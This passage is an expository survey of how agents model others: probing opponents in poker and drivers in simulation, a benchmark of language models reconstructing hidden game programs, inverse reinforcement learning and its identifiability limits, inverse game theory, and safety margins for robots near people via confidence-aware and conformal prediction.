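Guo's full method plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy for the first 20% of its hands to find where the opponent's visible actions differ from equilibrium. It uses the other 80% to probe those places. It then picks the permitted strategy that does best against the least favourable opponent still consistent with the data.

The main test used a simplified endgame of Texas hold'em, with ρ at 0.5 antes and ten runs for each opponent. The table gives the certified gain in antes per hand. This is the improvement over the equilibrium strategy's guarantee that the data support with 90% confidence. The last column shows what a permitted strategy could earn given exact knowledge of the opponent.

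| Opponent's mistake | Ordinary play only | Random probes | Targeted probes | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too often in the last betting round | 0.485 | 0.588 | 0.692 | 0.828 |
| Folds too often in the round before | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.735 |
| Calls too often with strong hands | 0.232 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 1.434 |

Targeted probing worked well against the first opponent. Against the other two, it certified only 13% and 21% of the possible gain, and random probes led to slightly higher actual earnings than targeted ones. Probing also needs many hands. With only 100,000, ordinary play certified more than targeted probing against all three opponents.

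The permitted loss isn't small either. At 0.5 antes a hand, it comes to 400,000 antes over 800,000 probing hands. Against the first opponent, the strategy learned by probing earned 0.122 antes a hand more than the one learned from ordinary play. At that rate, a modeller who had lost the full allowance would need about 3.3 million further hands to earn it back.

Guo tested three fixed probes against a public twin, which can't be detected by looking for unusual visible behaviour. The twin called more often with weak hands and folded more often with strong ones, in exact balance, so even ten million hands of ordinary play revealed nothing about it. The probes detected it in all 100 runs at 3,000 hands, with no false alarms in 100 runs against an equilibrium opponent. Exact twins are an extreme case. For 54 less contrived opponents, unlimited data on visible actions would typically be enough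 to certify 73% of the gain available to a permitted strategy, and adding probes would raise this to 91%.

All the estimates assume that the opponent is fixed. In another test, the twin corrected its mistakes halfway through the data. After a million hands, the strategy built from the whole record had a predicted value of 0.134 antes a hand but earned −0.328, well below the −0.065 that the equilibrium strategy guaranteed. The gap between prediction and result was wider after ten million hands. Losses stayed within the permitted limit throughout. A strategy fitted only to recent hands avoided the false prediction but only matched the equilibrium guarantee. The assumption also excludes opponents who recognise a probe and falsify their reply.

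### Edging forward to test a driver

The driver who always waits could learn more by edging forward. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a simulated robot car to choose such actions. The car estimates the probability that the other driver is attentive and updates it after each response, as in the two-type example of the courteous and assertive commuters. It plans actions to maximize the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the driver plus a weighted reward for driving well, which includes avoiding collisions.

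Edging forward helps the car tell attentive drivers from distracted ones. Suppose it starts with a 50% estimate that a driver is attentive. If the car stays put, both kinds of driver carry on, so its estimate doesn't change. But suppose 90% of attentive drivers slow down when it edges forward, and only 20% of distracted ones do. The estimate then rises to 82% if the driver slows down and falls to 11% if the driver doesn't.

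Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a driver's goals to demonstrations in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. They tested three situations where the robot car could nudge into the next lane, brake in front of the other driver or inch into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing gave more accurate estimates than passive observation for both attentive and distracted drivers. The differences were highly statistically significant, but the sample was small and young.

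The car also adjusted its probes as it learned. With distracted drivers, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even reversed. But unlike the poker player, it had no guaranteed worst-case value. Sadigh and colleagues chose the weight on the driving reward by experiment, so a large enough gain in information could in principle outweigh some risk of collision. Probing is also most dangerous with distracted drivers, the ones it is meant to identify, because they are the least likely to brake.

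Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays the same during the test, though they acknowledge that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. They didn't test whether people would accept being probed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also found that active probing outperformed passive learning in driving simulations, but still assumed an unchanging human model. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises the related concern that when an automated car questions or prepares its own driver, it helps to shape the behaviour it is observing.

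### Reconstructing a program from experiments

*RevengeBench* tests whether language models can design useful probes themselves. Its 75 hidden opponents are programs for playing five games, including poker and a snake game. A learner must write a program that behaves like a given hidden program. In each of five rounds, the learner watches the hidden program play 20 other opponents and can write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. The score, from 0 to 1, is based on how far the learner's actions differ from the hidden program's in the same situations.

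Across twelve models, the best submissions closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden one. GPT-5.5 closed 83% with a different set of coding tools and more reasoning. Much of this came from watching alone. For four models compared on the five games, probing reduced the distance from the hidden program in 16 of the 20 combinations, but by only 0.013 on average. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, at 0.052. In the snake game, GPT-5.4-mini's distance was 0.32 with probes and 0.21 without them.

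The gain may be small partly because the learner sees the situation behind each action, which leaves less for probes to uncover than in a poker game with hidden cards. The quality of the probes also varied. GPT-5 wrote a snake that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that games would last longer and produce more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Some models wasted probes on code that failed to run.

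The reconstructions still helped when five models wrote counter-strategies against 20 of the hidden programs. All five won more often with the reconstructed code than without it, though less often than with the real code. The weaker models gained most. The learners had reconstructed these 20 programs best, so the benefit would probably be smaller for the rest. None of the hidden programs adapted to the probes or tried to conceal its strategy.

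A small average distance, like a good payoff, can hide rare but important errors. If a car yields 99 times in 100, a response model that always predicts yielding will match 99 actions in 100 but miss every refusal to yield.

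## Inferring goals from behaviour, and what stays undetermined

A modeller can learn by counting and probing how another agent responds in situations that have already occurred. But a driver who has watched a commuter yield on a hundred dry mornings has no observations of what the commuter does in heavy rain. If the driver knew why the commuter yields, they could work out whether rain would change the response. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that reason as a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome, under which the observed behaviour makes sense. The modeller can then calculate which actions would serve the same goal in a new situation.

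### From optimal behaviour to a set of rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps later counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

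Suppose the agent takes action 1 in every state. (Relabelling the actions makes this true of any fixed behaviour.) The behaviour is optimal if action 1 always leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the definition of an optimal action. For all states at once, it becomes

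(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps acting as observed.

Only R is unknown, and many values of R satisfy the inequalities. Any reward that is equal in every state does, including R = 0, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore first described the whole set of rewards that fit, which later papers call the feasible set, and then gave algorithms that return a particular reward.

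### Two goals behind the same response

Suppose the driver edges into the lane, and the commuter can either brake or carry on. Carrying on brings a 20% chance of a crash, and braking loses the commuter 1 in time. Two different goals could explain why the commuter brakes:

- A careful commuter loses 10 in a crash, so carrying on loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average.
- A polite commuter loses 2 by pushing past someone who is waiting, whether or not there is a crash.

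Each commuter's payoff is 1 higher for braking than for refusing to yield. Under the noisy-rational formula with β = 5, each refuses 0.67% of the time, so we cannot tell them apart however many mornings like this we observe.

Now the driver waits behind the line to be safer, where the chance of a crash is only 2% if the commuter carries on. The polite commuter still loses 2 by pushing past, so their behaviour doesn't change. The careful commuter now loses only 0.2 on average by carrying on, which is better than losing 1 by braking.

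| Driver's position | Chance of a crash if the commuter carries on | Careful commuter refuses | Polite commuter refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edging into the lane | 20% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Behind the line | 2% | 98% | 0.67% |

The larger margin removed the careful commuter's reason to yield. A driver who had inferred the wrong goal would expect the commuter to yield, but the commuter would not.

### Maximum-entropy and Bayesian versions

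Ng and Russell's condition assumes flawless behaviour. If the commuter refuses on one of a hundred otherwise identical mornings, the condition implies that yielding and refusing are equally good, because a flawless agent would never choose the worse option. Later methods allow for mistakes by assuming noisy-rational choice or the closely related maximum causal entropy model.

A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Its action probabilities have the same exponential form as in the noisy-rational formula, but the payoff of each action includes the effect of noise in later choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A perfect planner might take the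 faster route, but someone who expects to make mistakes may prefer the direct train.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π P(action | situation, R).

This is the same update as the one over a library of types, but with rewards in place of types. Suppose the driver starts out thinking the commuter is equally likely to be careful or polite. After thirty yields while edging forward, the probabilities are still 50% each, because both goals predict those yields equally well. The predicted chance of refusal behind the line is then the average of 0.67% and 98%, or about 49%, so the driver waits. A method that returns a single reward would predict either 0.67% or 98%, depending on how it breaks the tie.

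### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which rewards lead to the same behaviour under the optimal, noisy-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models. Their results use four kinds of change to a reward:

- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This doesn't affect which action is best. Under the noisy models it has the same effect as changing β, so behaviour alone can't separate strong preferences from careful choice.
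- **Potential shaping** assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence.
- **Redistribution over outcomes** changes the rewards for what might follow an action while keeping their average the same. The careful and polite commuters differ in this way.
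- **Optimality-preserving changes** keep the same actions best in every state, but can change how much worse the other actions are.

If the agent is noisy-rational with a known β, its behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for a maximum causal entropy agent with a known noise weight. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the modeller uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all strategies in the same order. Optimal behaviour contains less information, because it determines which strategies are best but usually not how the others rank.

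The ambiguity matters once the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all strategies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. If the transition probabilities differ at all from those under which the modeller learned the reward, rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can differ by as much as 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

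A tiny change in the chance of a crash can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a reckless commuter gains 98 by getting through and loses 402 in a crash. With a 20% chance of a crash, carrying on loses 2 on average, so this commuter brakes as often as the other two. With a 19% chance, carrying on gains 3 on average, and the commuter almost always refuses to brake. The example depends on very large rewards that nearly cancel out. A modeller who can rule out such rewards gets smoother predictions, but needs knowledge from outside the record to do so.

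### When the assumed link from goals to behaviour is wrong

So far, the modeller has known how goals lead to actions. In practice, the modeller's assumptions about this link will be at least slightly wrong, a problem called misspecification. Skalse and Abate derived the exact conditions under which the inferred reward is still sound, given unlimited data.

| Assumed model | What the modeller wants to recover | Real behaviour that still gives the right answer |
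|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Best strategies | Only behaviour that fits the model exactly |
| Noisy-rational | Best strategies | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely in each state |
| Noisy-rational | Ranking of all strategies | Noisy-rational behaviour with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Ranking of all strategies | Maximum-causal-entropy behaviour with any noise weight |

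In the second row, a noisy-rational modeller will correctly infer that the commuter prefers to yield, even if the commuter sometimes fails to notice the driver. But it will still expect these lapses to become rarer as the stakes grow, so inferring the preference correctly doesn't ensure an adequate safety margin.

The noisy models aren't interchangeable either. A maximum-causal-entropy traveller may take the direct train more often even when the connecting route is better, so a modeller who assumes the traveller is noisy-rational may wrongly infer that the direct train is better.

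Errors in the assumed discounting are more serious. Suppose yielding loses the commuter 1 today but earns a favour tomorrow. The commuter values the favour at 4 and halves that value for each day of delay, so yielding gains 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. A modeller who assumes a daily discount factor of 0.9 can explain the same behaviour by valuing the favour at about 2.2. Both sets of assumptions predict the same response as long as favours arrive the next day. If the favour comes after three days, the modeller predicts a gain of about 0.6 from yielding, but the commuter expects a loss of 0.5 and refuses.

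In this example, a smaller error in the discount factor would do less damage, but this isn't guaranteed in general. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one on their scale, which they regard as a very large distance. The result applies to all three standard models and to most plausible alternatives. It matters in practice because all three models assume a constant discount factor, while a large body of behavioural research finds that people discount hyperbolically, so their discount rate falls as the delay grows.

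Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed behaviour itself can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they acknowledge real agents are unlikely to have. The theorems concern the worst case, so we can infer little from them about the typical one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

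### Learning goals and rationality together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's goals and their behavioural model, so learning the model from the same data doesn't resolve the ambiguity. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The commuter's yielding fits someone who wants to avoid crashes and plans well, but it also fits someone who wants crashes and plans badly.

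This leaves a helper with almost no guidance. Whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because the person's planning can be biased differently in each one.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three useless explanations come out close to the simplest possible:

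- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they were going to take anyway, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 for each of those actions, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex, but they offer this part as a conjecture. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a realistic explanation from its mirror image, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. (Both proofs assume a programming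 language that can express a few basic operations briefly.)

The mirror image matters less to a modeller who only needs a safety margin than it does to a helper. A commuter who hates crashes and plans well takes the same actions as one who loves crashes and always plans against their own wishes, so the driver can keep the same distance from both. The three useless explanations are a problem because they only restate the record, so the driver can't use them to predict what the commuter will do on the first rainy morning.

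### Four replies

Observing the agent in several environments can reduce this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who showed that it does so when the agent follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. In the commuter example, the driver can wait behind the line and watch without turning. A single yield there raises the probability that the commuter is polite from 50% to 98%. But the environments have to differ in a way that makes the two goals predict clearly different behaviour. If the driver only moved back far enough to lower the chance of a crash from 20% to 19%, telling the two goals apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 2,500 to 3,000 mornings.

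This reply works only if the modeller already knows how the commuter turns goals into actions, and if the commuter isn't deliberately masking a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann reply by adding normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. But in experiments by Slovic and Tversky (1974), people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

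*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detailed behavioural model with a limit on how badly the agent can choose. For each person observed, the modeller chooses a number ε and keeps every reward under which that person's behaviour falls at most ε short of the best possible. The feasible set contains the rewards that pass this test for everyone, so adding a person can shrink it but never enlarge it.

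The feasible-set method can recover the right rewards even if none of the observed agents was close to optimal, provided that their behaviour is varied enough and the declared limits are tight. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where its error becomes arbitrarily small while the errors of a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method stay fixed. It did better than these kinds of alternatives in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. Its main weakness is that if the declared limit ε is too small, the feasible set may exclude the true reward, and if ε is too large, the observations rule out few rewards.

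The last reply is that the modeller may not need the true goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. In the discounting example, the wrong discount factor and the wrong value for the favour cancelled out as long as favours came the next day. This reply is good when conditions stay the same, but a modeller who relies on it gives up the main advantage over counting, the ability to predict responses in new conditions.

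### Several players and the zero-payoff problem

The commuter's choice also depends on what the driver usually does. Inverse game theory allows for this by inferring all the players' payoffs together. It usually assumes that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and looks for payoffs that would make the observed strategies an equilibrium.

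*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) points out that payoffs of zero are consistent with any observed behaviour. If every outcome is worth the same, nobody can gain by changing strategy, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. A common remedy is to fix the form of the payoffs in advance and infer only a few parameters. The paper treats this inference as a contest in which one side picks parameters that make the observed play look rational and the other side looks for a profitable deviation. Its method runs in polynomial time for a large class of games. When fitted to data from Spanish electricity markets, it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method.

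Even with zero payoffs excluded, an equilibrium contains no information about how agents would respond to moves that nobody makes. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with the stag hunt. Say two hunters each get 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. A modeller who sees both always hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching alone.

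That observation also fits a game in which each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they differ and −1 if both hunt hare. If the modeller is one of the hunters and switches to hare, the other hunter's best response is to switch too in the first game, but to keep hunting stag in the second. The observation fits both games because the modeller had never hunted hare.

Freihaut and Ramponi can infer more by assuming that players are noisy. If one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, a modeller who knows how noisy each one is and that the payoffs are symmetric can calculate two payoff differences. Hunting stag is worth about 3 more than hunting hare when the other hunts stag, and about 1 less when the other hunts hare. These differences are enough to predict the best response to either move, although the individual payoffs remain unknown.

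Without symmetry or some similar assumption, the data determine only the average payoff of each action, weighted by how often the other player has used each of its own actions. When the modeller is that other player, the weights come from its own past behaviour. If it changes its behaviour, it needs an average with different weights, which the old data don't supply. Because of noise, the estimates also require more observations when some actions are rare. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of observations grows by a factor of 16 when the probability of the rarest action is halved.

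### How many observations the feasible set needs

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) asked how much data it takes to estimate the whole feasible set of payoffs for two players. Their learner sees only the actions, which the players draw independently from fixed strategies. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every payoff assignment in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa.

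If the players are in an exact equilibrium, the task can be impossible. For a commuter who always yields, yielding must be at least as good as refusing, which leaves a wide range of possible payoffs. But if the commuter refuses even once in a million mornings, the two options must be equally good, and the range shrinks to a single value. The driver would need about three million mornings to have a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. Since the true rate could always be lower, no fixed number of observations is enough.

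The problem becomes learnable if every action that the players use at all has at least some minimum probability π. The number of observations then grows in proportion to

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of actions each player has and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The first part is the time needed to see every action in use, and the second is the time needed to measure how often each one occurs. With two actions, π at 1%, δ at 5% and ε at 0.1, the parts come to about 300 and 500. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirement grows, not how many observations a real study would need.

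The other way out is to assume that the players are only approximately in equilibrium, so that each could gain at most α by changing strategy. A very rare refusal then no longer collapses the range. With α at 0.2, for example, a commuter who always yields could be losing at most 0.20 by yielding, while for one who refuses 5% of the time the limit is 0.21. The requirement becomes proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α).

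With the same settings, this comes to about 5,000 observations if α is 0.1 and 50,000 if α is 0.01. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better in either case, at least when ε is small. With a larger α, the driver needs less data but ends up with a wider set of possible payoffs.

In this method, the modeller counts how often each player takes each action, then keeps every set of payoffs for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues don't cover players who are still learning, a case they leave to future work.

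### Setting a margin against the worst member

Once it has a feasible set, the modeller can choose the action that does best under the least favourable goal in it:

choose a to maximise the minimum, over all goals θ in the set, of payoff(a, response of θ to a).

Suppose the driver chooses to pull out g seconds ahead of the commuter. On a dry road, the commuter loses k/g by braking, where k is unknown, and 1 by swerving past. The driver has seen the commuter brake for another car at a gap of 6 seconds and swerve past one at 3 seconds. If the commuter always chooses the option that loses less, the first observation means k is at most 6, and the second means k is at least 3.

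Now suppose rain makes braking twice as bad for the commuter. The commuter will brake if 2k/g is at most 1, so the gap must be at least 2k seconds. The midpoint of the range, k = 4.5, gives a gap of 9 seconds, but the worst case, k = 6, requires 12. The driver has found a margin for rain without ever seeing the commuter drive in it, which would have been impossible with a tally.

The margin grows if the commuter sometimes chooses badly. If the driver follows Kim and colleagues and allows for choices up to 0.2 worse than the best, the two observations leave k anywhere between 2.4 and 7.2. The driver also needs braking to be better than swerving by 0.2 to be sure the commuter will brake.

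| What the driver assumes | Possible values of k | Gap needed in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Best choices, midpoint of the range | 4.5 | 9 seconds |
| Best choices, worst member | 3 to 6 | 12 seconds |
| Choices up to 0.2 worse than the best, worst member | 2.4 to 7.2 | 18 seconds |
| The same, after also seeing the commuter brake at 5 seconds | 2.4 to 6 | 15 seconds |

One more observation reduces the margin by 3 seconds because it rules out the worst member. Another yield at 6 seconds would have changed nothing. The driver therefore learns most by watching how the commuter responds to gaps shorter than any that has led to a yield so far.

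All these gaps depend on how much worse rain makes braking. If rain makes braking three times as bad instead of twice, the 18-second gap has to be 27 seconds. The feasible set doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it describes only the commuter's goals.

The driver also assumed that swerving past lowers the commuter's payoff by 1. If it might lower it by only 0.2, swerving is never more than 0.2 worse than braking, so the commuter could swerve at any gap and still fit the assumptions. No gap is then long enough, and the driver is back to the maximin strategy of waiting forever. The zero-payoff problem has the same effect in any game, because if the feasible set includes a player who doesn't care about the outcome, its worst member can do anything. The modeller needs outside evidence that the other side has something to lose, and roughly how much, before a feasible set can justify anything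 less than full protection.

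## Setting physical distances from a model of human movement

The driver's gap in the rain depended on limits that the driver couldn't learn by watching the commuter. A robot moving among people faces a similar problem many times a second, because it has to choose how many metres to keep from someone who may be walking to a place its model doesn't include. The robot can check how well the model fits the person's current movement, and keep further away when the fit is poor. Or it can check how far off the model's predictions have been for other people, and allow for errors of that size.

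### Inferring confidence from each step

Fisac and colleagues measure the fit with β, the parameter in the noisy-rational formula. Their robot starts with several possible values of β and updates the probability of each whenever the person moves.

Suppose a person can take three actions, with Q values of 0, −1 and −2, and β is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

| Action | Q | Chance if β = 0 | Chance if β = 2 |
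|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | 0 | 33.3% | 86.7% |
| Step sideways | −1 | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| Step away from the goal | −2 | 33.3% | 1.6% |

At the start, the predicted chance of a step away is the average of 33.3% and 1.6%, or about 17%. If the person then steps away, the probability of β = 0 rises from 50% to about 95%, because that step is 21 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 2. The predicted chance that the next step is also away rises to 32%, and the forecast becomes nearly even across the three directions.

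Confidence returns more slowly, because a step towards the goal is only 2.6 times as likely under β = 2 as under the other value. It takes three such steps to make the two values roughly equally probable again.

Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β and can infer the person's destination in the same update. Between observations, they move the probabilities slightly back towards equality so that older steps count for less.

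The highest value of β on the list limits how close the robot can go. If β can only be 0 or 2, the predicted chance of a step away never falls below 1.6%, however directly the person walks. A robot that accepts at most a 1% risk would always have to avoid where that step leads.

### From a forecast to a flight path

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadcopter drone that flies at up to 0.25 metres a second around people walking at about 1 metre a second. The drone must stay out of a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person. It can't follow its planned path exactly, so a separate method, FaSTrack, calculates in advance the furthest it could stray. If this tracking error fits in a box 0.4 metres wide, the planner treats a square 0.7 metres wide around each planned position as the danger zone. It rejects the position if the total probability of the person being in that zone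 is above 1%.

The calculation therefore produces the distance rather than taking it as an input. When β falls, the forecast covers more of the room, positions that used to pass now exceed the 1% limit, and the drone takes a wider path. But if the forecast spread evenly over more than 49 square metres, any one danger zone would contain less than 1% of the probability, and the drone could fly anywhere. The test area was too small for this, at about 13 square metres.

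Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the version with inferred β kept further away from them than the other two and also finished sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, the version with inferred β finished several seconds sooner while keeping a similar distance from them.

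No drone was present when the people were recorded, so they couldn't react to one. The recordings fit the method's assumption that people ignore the robot, but they don't test it. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

### Several people in one room

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of forecast fast enough for several people at once. The system simulates 8,192 possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor, which takes about 8 milliseconds for one person. With five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, it updated its forecasts 11 times a second while a wheeled robot drove among them at an average of 0.7 metres a second.

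At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people covered most of the free floor. So Lu and colleagues ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This frees up space, but the forecasts no longer allow for a standing person suddenly setting off. Their planner penalises a position only if its collision probability is at least 10%, ten times the limit in the drone tests.

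Lu and colleagues report near-misses, without saying how many, and attribute them to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also saw people adjust to the robot, which the model leaves out. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) models part of this adjustment. Its robot estimates the probability that a person is concerned about it, updates the estimate after each action, and uses it to calculate the risk of collision, so the robot can plan around someone who is unlikely to make room.

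### Reachable regions prepared in advance

Nakamura and Bansal (2022) apply model confidence to cars in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*. They calculate a reachable region rather than a probability for each position. The region contains every position another driver could reach within three seconds using a permitted range of steering and acceleration.

The range of controls comes from Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts each control as a bell curve. Nakamura and Bansal divide the curve's variance by β, which runs from 0.03 to 1, so the curve is unchanged at β = 1 and nearly six times as wide at β = 0.03. Calculating a new region whenever β changes would normally take too long, so they train another neural network in advance on regions for many speeds and control ranges. Checking for a collision then takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

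The method was tested on two scenes chosen because Trajectron++ was likely to predict them badly. In one, a car approaches an intersection at 21 metres a second while another driver starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With confidence updating, the car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes smoothly to a stop. Without it, the car detects the danger only 10 metres before the line. Even its hardest braking needs 22 metres, so it stops in the middle of the intersection and the two cars collide. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign, and the car detects the danger 48 metres before the line with updating and 6 metres before it without.

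Two scenes are little evidence, especially since Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest value of β by hand to work on both. The permitted range is also narrow. It covers only the central 7.5% of the curve for each control, and even at the lowest confidence it covers just 41% of the original forecast. The regions are still large because the driver may hold the most extreme permitted action for the full three seconds, but the method gives no probability that the driver will stay inside them.

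### Conformal prediction

The methods above rely to different degrees on a model's probabilities or its forecast range. Conformal prediction instead measures the model's past errors, and it works with any predictor. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses it to plan paths around pedestrians.

The method needs calibration runs, which are recordings that played no part in training the predictor. The error score of a run is the distance between the person's predicted and actual positions at a chosen moment. If there are several people, the score is the largest of their errors. To get a margin that fails at most a share δ of the time, the modeller sorts the scores from k runs and takes the one in position

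p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 99 runs and δ at 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If nothing distinguishes a new run from those 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the margin. If the margin is 0.6 metres and the robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from people, it should plan to stay at least 1.1 metres from the predicted position.

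With 18 runs, p is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th error. The rule then sets the margin to infinity, since no finite distance would have a 95% guarantee. The modeller needs at least 19 runs to get a finite margin, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error.

The condition that nothing sets the new run apart is called exchangeability. Formally, it means that reordering the runs would not change the probability of seeing those errors. Independent recordings of similar people in similar places satisfy this condition. Ninety-nine consecutive video frames of one person don't, because an error in one frame makes a similar error likely in the next. Recordings from an office may not be valid for a school. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that people don't change course because of the robot, and the guarantee lapses if they do.

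### What the 95% averages over

A conformal guarantee holds on average over cases, so the margin can still fail every time for a particular group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that is right for everyone in A and wrong for everyone in B still achieves 90% coverage.

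If 5% of pedestrians run, a margin can be large enough for 95% of pedestrians but too small for every runner. The modeller could calibrate separately for runners, but this would require at least 19 recordings of them, and the robot would have to recognise a runner in time. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in the most general case, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual situation.

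The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the modeller might have collected. With 99 runs and a target failure rate of 5%, about one set in twenty would produce a margin that fails more than 9% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 runs, which typically gives a true coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

### Margins for a whole journey

A robot's margin must hold at every moment of a journey. Lindemann and colleagues ensure this by dividing the permitted failure rate among the time steps. With 20 steps and a total rate of 5%, each step gets 0.25%, and the minimum number of calibration runs rises from 19 to 399. They used 2,000 runs, so the margin at each step is the fifth-largest error. A few unusual cases therefore determine how far away the robot stays.

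The margins held throughout 498 of 500 simulated test runs, although the guarantee required only about 475. They were larger than necessary because dividing the failure rate among the steps allows for the worst case, in which no run has failures at more than one step. In practice, one run often has failures at several steps, since a person who is far from the predicted position at one moment is usually still far from it at the next.

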